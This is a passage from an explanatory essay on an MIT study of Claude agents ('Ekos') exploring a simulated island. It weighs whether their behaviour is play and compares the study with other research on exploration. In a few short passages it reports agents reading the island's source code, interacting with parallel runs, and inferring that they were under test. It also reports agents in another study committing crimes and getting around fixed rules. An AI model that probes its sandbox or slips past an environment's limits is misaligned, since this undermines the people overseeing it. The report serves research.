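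Two of these patterns consist of an agent studying itself, which was rare on the island. One likely reason is that an Eko has cubes and platforms to think about, while an agent with only text has little else. The researchers at MIT also removed one prompt for such thoughts by running the agents in a sandbox that hides the surrounding folders. In early runs without the sandbox, some agents inferred from those folders that they were the subjects of an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. An agent could still suspect an experiment from the hourly warning that somebody is about to reset it, and that suspicion might encourage it to do something worth watching.

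Szeider also had the models assess the behaviour, and each showed stable biases in judging itself and the others. That is a reason for some caution about the MIT comparison, because Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the activities of both Claude agents and their competitors. Any bias is probably small here, since judging whether an agent recorded a tower takes less interpretation than judging whether it was reflecting on its nature.

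Nautilus' *This Is What Happens When AI Talks to Itself* describes how Anthropic connected two copies of an earlier model, Claude 4 Opus, in a conversation with prompts such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", an invitation very like the one the Ekos received. The copies ended up exchanging blissful messages with Sanskrit and emojis. The models are different, so the comparison is loose, but a free invitation evidently doesn't lead to building and experiments by itself. Having something to build with probably helps.

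Emergence AI's experiment of May 2026, which set up five simulated towns of AI agents, had much more dramatic results, and they differed by model. The agents in the town of xAI's Grok died out within four days, after 183 crimes, according to Fortune (2026). The creators, who include Emergence's chief executive Satya Nitta, concluded that over long periods agents begin to test the limits of their environment and sometimes find a way around fixed rules. Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, describes a similar split, in which some models made stable homes and others burned everything down.

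Ekos also tested limits when they could. Besides reading the island's source code, some agents in the early runs found parallel runs and started interacting with them. Otherwise the two experiments have little in common. The agents in the towns could break rules and harm their neighbours, and they had to keep themselves alive, whereas an Eko is alone and can't starve or drown. Because of these differences, we can't conclude from the thirteen peaceful Claude agents that Claude is more peaceful than Grok, or predict from Grok's crimes how it would behave on the island.

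The towns are also harder to interpret as a comparison of models. Their inhabitants react to one another, and a single early theft could set off reprisals, so a whole town counts as one run however many agents live in it. If each model had only one town, the outcome may depend as much on a bad first day as on the model. On the MIT island, results varied widely across thirteen separate starts with the same model. One agent stood on the Spire in its second hour, and another never left the ground.

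## Whether the behaviour counts as play

Cloos and colleagues open their paper with a line from Huizinga's *Homo Ludens* (1938): "Animals play, so they must be more than merely mechanical things." If an Eko plays, either it is more than a mechanism or Huizinga was wrong to assume that nothing merely mechanical could play. The researchers don't choose between these. They treat play as a form of behaviour, look for four signs that earlier writers had described in people and animals, and leave open whether the agent has any fun.

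### The four signs

Agents often made things unnecessarily hard for themselves. In its twenty-ninth hour, agent 1 built a monument it called the Cathedral and placed eight cubes around it as "sentinels". After successfully hopping from one sentinel to the next, it announced that it would go round the whole circle without touching the ground, although walking would have been much easier. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game partly as voluntarily accepting unnecessary obstacles. Huizinga also considered rules central to play, and thought that players adopt them freely and then treat them as binding.

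Some of the researchers' other examples fit Suits's definition less well. In its seventeenth hour, agent 6 decided to reach a height of 30, which was an arbitrary target. The agent could reach it by any means it liked, so it is hard to say what the unnecessary obstacle was.

The agents also kept returning to activities they had already finished, and rarely did them the same way twice. Agent 1 began throwing a cube up and catching it in its sixth hour. By its twenty-eighth hour, it had added greater heights, timing rules and more objects, and had developed its own versions of juggling. Burghardt requires play to be repeated in a similar but not rigid form, which excludes, for example, the pacing of a caged animal. The researchers also cite agent 12's long series of drawings, although its list of earlier subjects helped keep them different.

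In its twentieth hour, agent 10 laid twelve cubes in a circle, thirty degrees apart, as the face of a clock. When the real time reached 16:00 UTC, it walked to the four o'clock position and stood there as the hour hand. The French sociologist Roger Caillois called this kind of make-believe *mimicry*, in which the player accepts an imaginary world while knowing that it is pretence. The agents seem to have distinguished the pretence from reality. Agent 9 built a sundial even though it knew that nothing on the island casts a shadow. Other agents used the golden ring as a necklace, a compass needle and a wishing well.

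Finally, the researchers look for activity that agents pursue for its own sake. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget described play as exercising actions purely for "the pleasure of functioning", and Burghardt similarly wrote that the performance is its own gratification. Near the end of its twenty-second hour, agent 1 noticed twenty-five cubes that its rock throws had scattered over the plain, and called them an "accidental stone forest". It knew that the reset would remove them, so it took a last walk among them, threw one into the sky and said goodbye to the island until the next session.

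This sign is the hardest to see in a recording because it concerns why an agent acts. The researchers' main example is agent 10 withdrawing its juggling record, which a faulty program had produced. In RFID世界网's repost of the *MIT Technology Review* article, Norelli calls this play, because a player sets a challenge, works to meet it and keeps making it harder. But the agent could equally have been fixing a bug, which coding assistants do routinely and which isn't usually called play.

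### How the signs compare with Burghardt's definition

The researchers' list combines theories of human games with theories of animal play. Burghardt's own definition has five criteria, and behaviour must meet all of them to count as play. The table gives them as biologists usually cite them.

| Burghardt's criterion | Corresponding sign in the MIT study |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is not fully functional in the setting where it occurs | Partly, goals pursued for their own sake |
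| It is spontaneous, voluntary, pleasurable or done for its own sake | Goals pursued for their own sake |
| It differs from the serious version, for example by being incomplete, exaggerated or early in life | None |
| The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid form | Return with variation |
| The animal is well fed, healthy and free of stress | None |

Burghardt's five criteria for play do not include self-made rules or make-believe, although he discusses pretence elsewhere under the name "nonliterality". A kitten chasing a leaf can meet all five without inventing a rule.

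The criterion that play differs from the serious version of the same behaviour is hard to apply to an Eko. A puppy's play bite differs from its bite in a real fight, but an agent on the island has no serious cube-stacking to compare with its idle stacking. The later tests provide something close to a serious version, because the agents built towers on instruction. The researchers could compare recordings of the same agent building freely and on instruction to see whether the free building is looser or more elaborate.

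The stress criterion has the opposite problem. An Eko is never hungry, ill or hunted, so it always meets the criterion, and meeting it is very weak evidence of play. The criterion is informative for animals because the same animal may play when it is safe and stop when it is frightened or starving.

According to *Media Monitor*, Burghardt agrees that the work meets some of his five criteria for play. His definition requires all five, so this does not amount to saying that the agents played.

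### A catalogue of 682 episodes

To find out how common the four signs were, the researchers gave an LLM judge the transcripts and episodic memory of 23 thirty-hour runs, one run at a time, and asked it to list every episode that showed at least one sign. It listed 682 episodes, of which 495 were in the thirteen Claude runs (about 38 per run), 75 in the five GPT-5.5 runs (15 per run) and 112 in the five Kimi runs (about 22 per run). The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents took up a much narrower range of activities than the Claude agents, but by this count they still played.

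Agent 1's hat is a good example of an entry. In its fourth hour, the agent threw a cube straight up, and the cube landed on its head and stayed there. The agent decided that this was a hat. It wrote a program for walking about in it, timed how long it stayed on and tried to add another. It put the hat on again in its sixth hour "just for fun". In its tenth, two cubes collided in the air and landed on its head as a stack, and the agent then tried to balance a tower of three. The judge credited the episode with self-made rules, variation and make-believe, which seems right.

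The judge's instructions required evidence of a physical action in the transcript for every episode, so talk alone did not count. Repeated attempts at one unfinished action did not count as variation. The researchers also told the judge that finding no episodes would be acceptable, to avoid pushing it towards a large number.

Under the instructions, a goal that the agent set for itself could count as a self-made rule as long as it was new. The first entry in the catalogue is agent 1's decision to climb the Spire. The judge credited it with self-made rules, although climbing to the top by any available means is a goal rather than a rule. An agent with no assigned task has to set its own goals to do anything deliberate, so this part of the definition comes close to counting deliberate activity as play.

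The instructions also gave a judge a way to identify activity "pursued for its own sake". An episode qualified if the agent altered, abandoned, suspended or reinterpreted one of its own goals in a way that showed the activity mattered more than the goal. But an agent that drops a goal because it is only loosely committed to it can look much like one that has lost track of what it was doing or met an obstacle it cannot get past.

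The number of episodes also doesn't measure how long the agents spent playing, because episodes differ in length and some overlapped. Of the 682, 520 fit within a single hour and the other 162 spread over several, in one case 29. The hat counts as one episode, although agent 1 returned to it twice.

The judge also wrote the titles and summaries, and its wording can affect how playful an episode seems. Agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a cube to the sea and laid out four cubes in a diamond as a memorial. In the account that Wright quotes, the agent then "performs a small rite", walking to each point of the diamond and then standing at its centre for the rest of the session. The walk was clearly deliberate. The long stand may have been part of the rite, but the recording would look the same if the agent had gone idle after its walk.

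The catalogue would be much easier to interpret with a baseline from the one-hour tests, where agents worked on assigned goals. The average Claude exploration run had about 1.3 episodes per hour. If the judge found nearly as many in the tests, it would be responding largely to how Claude approaches and writes about any task. If it found hardly any, that would be good evidence that Claude behaves differently when it explores freely.

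### Scores from 0 to 100

The researchers also compared three Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7. The judge this time was Claude Opus 5, a newer model. It read three runs at once, one from each model, with the names removed and the order shuffled. Because the Haiku and Sonnet runs lasted ten hours, it saw only the first ten hours of the Opus runs.

Opus 5 had to report every episode that deserved at least 50 points on any of the four signs, and score it on all four. The researchers supplied examples of ordinary human play to calibrate the scale.

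| Sign | Worth 0 | Worth 50 | Worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made rules | Moving a ball towards a target | Requiring exactly three bounces before every attempt | Adding a boundary, a line to shoot from, restarts and a target of five hits in a row |
| Return with variation | Practising a melody until it is right, then stopping | Coming back later and playing it once with a new tempo and rhythm | Returning to it throughout a long improvisation, in several different versions |
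| Make-believe | Carrying things in a cardboard box | Sitting in the box and rowing with a stick | Flying the box as a spacecraft, from launch to landing, with a bowl for a helmet |
| Goals pursued for their own sake | Joining and separating magnetic rods to no particular end | Deciding to build a tower and widening the base when it wobbles | Turning the unfinished tower into a bridge, then adding a branch |

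The rubric's name for the last of these, "flexible self-direction", is more accurate, because the score measures whether someone sets a goal and is willing to change it. An architect who turned a tower into a bridge for a fee would score as highly as a child who did it for pleasure, even though Piaget's definition depends on the pleasure.

For each sign, the researchers added up an agent's scores across all its episodes. The totals increased from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, and Opus's total was about five times Haiku's for every sign.

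Adding up episode scores rewards quantity. An agent with twenty episodes worth 50 points each gets 1,000, while an agent with five worth 100 each gets 500, although many people would call the second agent more playful. The total also depends on how the judge divides the transcript into episodes. Two appearances of a hat could earn 120 points as separate episodes worth 60 each, but only 80 as a single episode. The rubric has detailed rules about this, but a long, untidy transcript will leave room for judgement.

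The cut-off at 50 can exaggerate differences between agents. Suppose two agents each have ten episodes, and the first agent's episodes deserve 55 on every sign while the second's deserve 45. The first agent gets 550 points per sign. The second gets zero instead of 450, because the judge does not report any of its episodes.

For these reasons, a model with five times the score isn't necessarily five times as playful, and the ranking of the three models is more trustworthy than the ratio. Reporting the number of episodes and the average score per episode separately would help distinguish a model that starts more projects from one that makes each project more elaborate. The score also depends on skill, because the rubric counts only actions with a visible result in the simulated world. An agent inclined to make clock faces out of cubes will score lower if it can't get the cubes to stay where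 it puts them.

The judge, Opus 5, is a Claude model, but so are all three competitors, so a preference for Anthropic's products over other companies' cannot explain the ranking. Opus 5 might still favour the model whose writing is most like its own, because the style remains after the names are removed. It also reads the three transcripts side by side, although the researchers tell it to apply the same standard to each.

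The bigger difficulty is that the judge and the players learned what play looks like from much the same human writing. If Opus 4.7 has learned to produce scenes that people would recognise as play, Opus 5 has probably learned to recognise them. Its scores are therefore decent evidence that the behaviour resembles human descriptions of play, but that resemblance isn't in dispute. Human judges would share some of this weakness because they would read the same commentary by the agents, but they could also watch the replays without it. Make-believe would be the hardest sign of play to find that way, because a viewer would see agent 10's hour hand only as a lobster standing near a cube.

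### The role-play objection

Eunice Yiu told *MIT Technology Review* that the models could be genuinely playing, "but we don't know based on the paper", as quoted in Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026). She would want more evidence of cognition and motivation before classifying the behaviour as play. One Slashdot reader was more dismissive, commenting that the researchers had told the agents to find something to do and the agents had done so.

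The more careful version of this objection is that the agents were playing a role. On the island, the model may have been writing the part of a curious castaway, just as it normally writes the part of a helpful assistant. Under its standing instructions, the model is supposed to "embody" the persona in SOUL.md. Cloos conceded in the same article, as RFID世界网 relays it, that all of this could be role-play.

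The runs without SOUL.md are only partial evidence against the objection. Removing the persona did not clearly narrow the range of activities, but the catalogue and the scores leave out those five agents, so it is unclear how much of the make-believe remained. A model without a written persona could also fall back on a character it learned in training.

The objection is weaker against some of the four signs than others. A person who is only pretending to be a chess player, but who makes legal moves against an opponent, is playing chess. Similarly, agent 1 really did go round its sentinels without touching the ground, and it could have failed. The objection doesn't rule out make-believe either, because an agent pretending to be a creature that wears a cube as a hat still has to treat the cube as a hat. The variations between successive drawings are also present in the recordings, regardless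 of who counts as the artist.

If the agents were role-playing, they may not have acted for the sake of the activity. An actor hired to play a child at play may do everything the child does, but for money. If the model hopped between cubes because that was the most likely continuation of a story about a playful agent, the hopping was still a game by Suits's standard of unnecessary obstacles, but it may have had nothing to do with the pleasure Piaget associated with play. Yiu is therefore right to ask for evidence about motivation.

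Isola concedes much of this when he stresses that the system learned from human culture. That history explains why the agents bowled and played basketball, but it doesn't settle whether they were playing, since children also learn these games from other people. But a child has an urge to play before anyone teaches it a game, and nobody knows whether training gave Opus 4.7 anything comparable. Isola told Wright that he thinks of Eko as akin to an animal, "but an alien animal". If he is right, definitions of play made for children and rats may wrongly include or exclude what Eko does.

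### Whether usefulness answers it

Cloos replied that the agents were not merely fantasising about play, because the play also helped them learn. In the paper, Cloos and colleagues similarly argue that replaying memorised examples cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the agents were in an unfamiliar world and learned things there that later improved their performance.

These are good answers to the objection that the agents were just telling stories. The agents could not have learned that a particular rock makes cubes by making up a story about throwing it. They had to act, observe the result and write it down, and the tests confirm that some of what they wrote was true and useful.

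The agents' later scores don't answer the objection that they were only role-playing. We would expect the same scores whether the agents played for the sake of playing or performed the part of someone who does, because people learn from playing roles. An actor who spends thirty hours playing a carpenter with real wood and real tools will learn something about carpentry. Role-play doesn't require a memorised script either, since a good improviser can stay in character in an unfamiliar place without one.

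The older theories do not define play by its usefulness. Burghardt's definition allows play to bring later benefits but does not require them, and plenty of useful exploration, such as surveying a building site, is not play. The researchers also say the agents' activities were not for a practical result, which is in some tension with the memory template, where agents are asked to record techniques that will guide future behaviour. An agent that explored mainly to fill its memory file might do very well in the tests, but it would have been playing less by the researchers' fourth sign of play.

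It is also uncertain which activities produced the gains. The memory edits trace some of them to techniques such as rock-shattering, and none of the edits concerned a hat, a memorial or a clock. But agents could also learn techniques while playing. The catalogue counts agent 1's five-hour campaign to climb the Spire as play, and during it the agent learned that it could carry the rock and stand on it. One could test the connection between play and the gains by checking whether the agents with the highest play scores also did best afterwards. With thirteen agents, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be significant at the usual threshold, so the test would detect only a strong connection.

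Katwala ends his article by suggesting that the difference between playing and imitating play may not matter. He is probably right for a developer who wants more capable agents, because a correct note about the rock is equally useful either way. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to know what the agents would do under other conditions, because an agent that only imitates play would stop when given a different role, while one that is playing might continue.

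The researchers could test for that difference by giving the model a part that discourages play, such as a literal-minded clerk who dislikes games, and seeing whether it still builds constellations. If it did, role-play would be a much weaker explanation. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a playful agent might also act the part it was given.

Research on animals offers another approach. Wright mentions that rats are especially fond of play-fighting after a period of isolation, which suggests that they want to play rather than merely happen to. Researchers could keep an Eko at a dull assigned chore for most of an hour, then release it and compare it with an agent that had been free all along. They would have to do this within a single session, because any appetite for play built up during the chore could carry over after a reset only if the agent had written it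 down.

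## How this differs from other ways of learning without a task

### Rats in a maze

A 1930 experiment used much the same design as the MIT study, with rats instead of agents. The psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze, each rat once a day. One group always found food at the end and another never did, according to UCF Pressbooks' *Psych in Real Life*. The third group found nothing for ten days, then found food on the eleventh.

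The rats in the third group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so it could not affect their performance until day 12. That day they already did as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze*. Many psychologists of the time thought that animals learn through reward, because an action that leads to food becomes more likely. If so, the third group should have started learning on day 11 and caught up slowly. The rats must instead have learned the layout while wandering around unrewarded.

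Psychologists call this latent learning, because it stays hidden until the animal has a use for it. A second textbook figure, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, shows that the rats that never found food improved only a little in seventeen days. The third group's behavior in its first ten days gave little sign of how much it knew.

An Eko's thirty hours on the island correspond to the rats' ten days in the maze without food, and the later tasks correspond to the food. Tolman and Honzik compared their wandering rats with rats that had worked for food from the start, so they could conclude that wandering had taught about as much as rewarded practice. But Cloos and colleagues compared their agents with newcomers, which are like rats that have never seen the maze. They had no group that had practised the tasks, so they can conclude only that exploring was better than no experience.

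The rats also had far fewer things they could learn. A maze has one layout, and the food was at the end, so nearly anything a rat learned by wandering was likely to help it reach the food. An Eko could spend its time learning to draw a butterfly, which doesn't help it get objects onto the Spire.

### Paying an agent for surprise

In reinforcement learning, an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. Researchers have therefore built rewards for curiosity into the agent itself, an idea that goes back at least to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. A well-known version comes from Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. Their agent predicts what will happen after each of its actions, and the worse the prediction, the more reward it gets:

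*r* = (*η* / 2) × ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖²

A state here is a list of numbers describing the situation. The squared double bars mean taking the difference for each number in the list, squaring it and adding up the results. The factor *η* scales all the rewards.

Agent 1 received no curiosity reward, but its first mid-jump throw can show how one would be calculated. The agent expected the cube to peak at about 26 metres, and it reached 32.24. If the peak were the only number to predict and *η* were 1, the reward would be 6.24² / 2, or about 19.5. A later prediction that was off by one metre would earn 0.5, and one that was off by ten centimetres would earn 0.005. The reward shrinks as the agent learns, so the agent has to find something else it cannot yet predict. SOUL.md describes an Eko as easily bored, whereas in a curiosity-driven agent something like boredom results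 from the shrinking reward.

The arithmetic also contains a trap. Suppose the agent comes across a television showing white noise, an example that Pathak and colleagues take from Schmidhuber. Say the picture has 42 by 42 pixels, the size of the images their own agents received, and each pixel is 0 or 1 at random. The best possible guess for every pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. The reward is then

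1,764 × 0.5² / 2 = 220.5

at every step, for as long as the agent keeps watching. There is nothing to learn from the noise, but no other activity is likely to pay so well. Leaves moving in the wind cause the same trouble.

One proposed solution is to reward the agent for getting better at predicting, since it can't get better at predicting noise. Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure such progress, so they changed what the agent predicts. They trained a network to work out which action the agent had taken from the situations before and after it. The network has to represent the things the agent can affect, but it can ignore leaves moving in the wind. The agent then predicts the next state in terms of this network's features rather than the raw pixels, so it no longer earns a reward for failing to predict how the leaves move.

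This doesn't obviously deal with randomness that the agent itself causes. If the cubes from the island's rock scatter in ways that are hard to predict, an agent rewarded for prediction errors might keep throwing the rock indefinitely. An Eko can decide that it has seen enough, as agent 9 did after a few throws.

Curiosity rewards work well in simple games. With no reward from the game, Pathak's agent got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* In a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, it learned to walk down the corridors instead of bumping into walls. It also explored later *Mario* levels faster than an agent starting from scratch, so its experience without a task carried over, as an Eko's does. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) describes a later method that outperformed Pathak's on ten Atari games chosen because they are hard to explore.

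These systems store what they learn in their weights. Their designers also decide in advance what counts as interesting, which Cloos and colleagues say is true of curiosity methods generally. No formula rewarded an Eko for anything it did on the island. But Pathak's agent had to learn even to walk down a corridor from its own experience, whereas an Eko starts with a model already trained on text about mazes, towers and basketball. That earlier training may have given the Eko part of what the formula gives Pathak's agent.

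### A guarantee for any later reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out mathematically how much exploration an agent needs in a simple world to prepare for any task. The agent first explores without any reward. It then has to stop exploring and is given a reward function, which may be chosen to be as awkward as possible. The agent must work out a nearly optimal plan using only its recorded experience.

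Their algorithm needs a number of practice episodes that grows roughly as

*H*⁵ × *S*² × *A* / *ε*²

leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that matters less when *ε* is small. *S* is the number of different states the world can be in, *A* is the number of actions available, and *H*, the horizon, is the number of steps in an episode. *ε* is the permitted shortfall: the agent's plan must earn, on average, within *ε* of the best possible total reward per episode, where a single step earns between 0 and 1.

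In a maze with 100 squares and four possible moves, *S*² × *A* is 40,000. Doubling the number of squares raises it to 160,000, and halving the permitted shortfall also multiplies the number of episodes by four. If the agent knew the reward from the start, the corresponding factor would be *S* × *A*, or only 400. Jin and colleagues prove that the extra factor of *S* is unavoidable if the agent must be ready for every possible reward. Roughly speaking, the agent has to learn how likely each of the *S* states is to follow from every combination of state and action, because any state might turn out to be valuable.

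In this "reward-free" exploration, the algorithm makes up its own rewards, because wandering at random could take exponentially long to reach a remote state. It picks a state and a step in the episode, assigns a reward of 1 to being in that state at that step and 0 to everything else, and uses an ordinary reinforcement-learning method to find ways of getting there. It repeats this for every state at every step. Then it chooses among the resulting routes at random, follows them many times and records what happens. From the records it estimates the probability of every transition, and any standard planning method can use those estimates once the real reward is known.

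The algorithm can safely ignore any states that are almost impossible to reach, because a state that no plan reaches more than once in a million episodes hardly affects the average reward.

Later researchers reduced the power of *H*, according to the survey of earlier work in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They also studied an easier problem, in which the agent prepares for only *N* possible rewards instead of all of them. The logarithm of *N* then replaces the extra factor of *S*. This problem is closer to the MIT tests, which had four tasks. The natural logarithm of four is only about 1.4, so preparing for a few unknown tasks can take far less exploration than preparing for every possible reward.

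None of these guarantees applies to an Eko, mainly because they require a world with a manageable number of states. The island covers roughly 10,000 square metres. If one divides it into one-metre squares and ignores height and rotation, the rock, the ring and twelve identical cubes can lie on it in about

10,000¹⁴ / 12! ≈ 2 × 10⁴⁷

ways. The square of that number is above 10⁹⁴, and an Eko had thirty episodes, if each hour between resets counts as one.

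An Eko also doesn't try to cover its world. The theorem holds because the algorithm visits everywhere it can, while agent 12 spent thirty hours on the ground. An Eko keeps notes, some of them false, instead of a complete record to plan from. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that writes down that jumping is useless and treats that as true.

An Eko has prior knowledge instead. The algorithm treats every state as a separate case, so it can't use what it learns about one square to predict what will happen on the next. When agent 1 found that a cube thrown in mid-jump keeps some of the jump's speed, it immediately expected the same to happen on a raised platform. This kind of generalisation makes thirty episodes useful, but no theorem establishes how reliable it is.

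### Agents told to invent their own tasks

Language models made it possible to ask an agent, in English, to think of something to do. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did this in the video game *Minecraft*, where players gather materials and make tools from them. It used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, without changing its weights.

Voyager works in a fixed loop. The software describes the agent's surroundings, possessions, and earlier successes and failures, and prompts GPT-4 for the next task. The prompt gives the overall aim as "to discover as many diverse things as possible" and adds that the task should not be too hard. GPT-4 then writes a program for the task. The software runs the program and returns any error messages, and a second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. If it is, the software saves the program in a library under a description of what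 it does. If the task is still incomplete after four rounds of corrections, the software requests a different one.

When a new task comes up, Voyager finds the five most relevant programs in its library and gives them to the model, which can combine them into longer ones. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison.

Wang and colleagues also ran an earlier test similar to the MIT one. They put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen, with and without the library. The agent had three attempts at each task, with at most fifty rounds of prompting per attempt.

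| Task | Rounds needed with the library | Rounds needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one of three attempts failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Bucket of lava | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

Three attempts per task are very few, but the library helped every time. It even helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which failed all twelve attempts without the library and succeeded in four with it. The MIT study therefore came three years after the idea that an agent can explore first, save what it learns outside its weights and then do better at unfamiliar tasks.

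The activities were different, however, because every program in the library came from a task that the software had requested and the second copy of GPT-4 had approved. The loop didn't allow for activities like building a memorial to a lost ring. GPT-4 had also learned a great deal about *Minecraft* in training, and Wang and colleagues deliberately used that knowledge to choose the tasks. An Eko has plenty of general knowledge about cubes and gravity, but its training can't have included a guide to the island.

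The approval step keeps programs that fail its check out of the library. The MIT agents had no such safeguard, so an Eko can mark any note "verified" without outside confirmation. The drawback of the check is that a library of successful programs has no obvious place for a general remark about how thrown objects move.

Cloos and colleagues name a different system as the closest to Eko in architecture. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a language model a lasting memory file, an instruction to be curious, and tools to list, read and write files. Their agent worked in a folder on a computer and had no body. At the start of each run, it had to propose its own task unless a user supplied one.

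The agent solved its own tasks very well, but the tasks it chose were unoriginal. Left alone for several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues think the agent chose them because they are common in the model's training data. It explored its folder only when the instructions encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files.

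Some of the repetition came from poor notes. The agent would finish a task without recording it, or record the answer without the question, and then set itself the same task in the next run. Its tasks became more varied when the researchers told it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. Agent 12 avoided this problem because it had a list of its earlier drawings.

The island agent may have been more inventive because it had a body and an island to explore, or because it ran on a stronger model. Nachkov and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights that can run on a good laptop. The MIT researchers used Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models of its time, and saw a much narrower range of activities from GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. Nobody has put Qwen3-4B on the island or given Claude Opus 4.7 the bare folder under the same instructions, so the effect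 of the model can't be separated from the effect of the environment. Nachkov and colleagues also reported only their observations and did not test whether the agent got better at anything.

### Exploring before the tasks arrive

Several groups have measured this since, mostly for practical reasons. For example, a company that connects an agent to new applications would like it to learn how they work before the first customer arrives. *SkillWeaver* (2025) had web agents explore sites on their own and turn what they learned into small reusable programs. Their success rate rose by 31.8 per cent on a standard set of test websites and by 39.8 per cent on real ones. These are relative gains, so an agent that succeeded at 30 per cent of tasks before would now succeed at about 40 per cent.

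The most similar experiment, *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026), came out five months before the MIT study. It placed language models in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. Each model had up to 100 steps and no task, only an instruction to explore freely and gather as much useful information as possible. It then summarised what it had found, and a small fixed model, Qwen3-4B, attempted a series of tasks with the summary in its prompt. Because the same model always did the tasks, any difference in the scores had to come from the exploration.

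The researchers also listed the places, objects and possible actions that a good explorer should find in each world, and counted how many each model found. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 per cent of them, and its summaries raised the small model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, from 23.4 to 32.0. GPT-4.1 found about half and raised the rate by 2 points. All the small open models in the comparison found less than a third, and their summaries made the results slightly worse. Qwen3-4B did 2.2 points worse with its own notes than with none.

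The size of the gain depended heavily on which model explored, which fits the large differences between models on the island. Training may partly explain this. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for completing tasks, its coverage in free exploration fell from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. When they alternated those rewards with rewards for discovering things, the model got better at the tasks, and a period of exploration now improved its performance instead of hurting it. They trained only small models this way, so it's unclear whether a model like Opus 4.7 would gain as much.

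More exploration isn't always better. In *Studying Without a Syllabus*, Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 4.8 study an unfamiliar set of files and tools and choose what to leave behind to help a later agent, such as an index, a guide or a program. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then did the tasks. The researchers also tried two methods with a fixed procedure. Across all methods and all six sets of tasks, preparation beat no preparation in 21 of 24 comparisons. On tasks involving a fictional law firm's documents, for example, the average score rose from 0.260 to 0.361 when Opus 4.8 chose how to study.

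Samuel and colleagues varied the budget for studying from $1 to $50 in three of the six settings. A larger budget clearly helped only with the law firm's documents. They suspect that current models don't plan differently when they have more to spend, and just do more of the same. An Eko may also have done more of the same for much of its thirty hours. The MIT researchers tested their agents only at the end, so it is impossible to tell whether the agents had already written the useful notes after five hours.

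Freedom to choose was not always an advantage either. On a collection of about 100,000 documents, the free study agent raised the score from 0.197 to 0.247, but a fixed procedure that sorted the documents by topic raised it to 0.471. In one case, an incomplete guide led the later agent to general pricing documents instead of the two files it needed.

*PREPING* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared free exploration with practice on tasks the agent invented itself. One copy of a model proposed a task, another attempted it, and a third judged whether the task had been possible. Lessons from impossible tasks were kept out of the notes. The proposer also tracked which tools it had neglected, so that the practice would not keep using the same few. Scores were averaged over three sets of tests.

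| Preparation | Everyday apps (AppWorld) | Calling functions (BFCL v3) | Using online tools (MCP-Universe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| Free exploration | 54.7 | 46.1 | 33.1 |
| Exploration steered towards neglected tools | 55.6 | 43.9 | 34.6 |
| Practice on invented tasks | 70.2 | 53.1 | 37.5 |

Free exploration helped in all three cases, but practice helped more, and far more on AppWorld. Choi and colleagues explain that an agent exploring freely tends to try tools one at a time, while a task forces it to combine them. Checking was just as important. When the agent practised without the judge or the other controls, its notes lowered its success rate on the standard AppWorld tasks from 69.6 to 47.8 per cent. Adding only the judge raised it to 78.2 per cent.

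It isn't obvious which row of the table an Eko belongs in. Nobody asked it to invent tasks, but it often did, and some were demanding. Getting an object onto all eleven platforms in an hour requires an agent to combine carrying, climbing and throwing, much as a good practice task would. An Eko spent other hours on constellations. If Choi's explanation is right, the hours spent on demanding tasks should have helped more in the later tests than the hours spent on constellations.

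### How new the study is

The table compares these systems with Eko by who picks the activity, what drives it and where the learning goes.

| Study | Who chooses the activity | What drives it | Where the learning is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolman and Honzik's rats | The rat, within one maze | No food until day 11 | The rat's brain |
| Pathak and colleagues | The network in training | A reward for failed predictions | Model weights |
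| Jin and colleagues | A fixed algorithm | Invented rewards for reaching each state | A complete record of the exploration |
| Wang and colleagues (Voyager) | GPT-4, when the software asks for a task | A request for variety, and a check on success | A library of programs |
| Nachkov and colleagues | The model, at a set point in each run | An instruction to be curious and propose a task | A text file |
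| Ye and colleagues (before their own training) | The model | An instruction to explore and gather information | A summary in the prompt |
| Choi and colleagues | A copy of the model that proposes tasks | A record of neglected tools, and a check on feasibility | A written playbook |
| Samuel and colleagues (free study) | The model | An instruction to prepare for unknown tasks | Files of any kind |
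| Cloos and colleagues | The model | A curious persona and automatic requests to continue | Two memory files and saved programs |

Storing what an agent learns in files is not new, and Cloos and colleagues place Eko among the many agents that learn by writing. Ralf Der and Georg Martius had already used the phrase "playful machine" as the title of a 2012 book about robots whose movements organise themselves.

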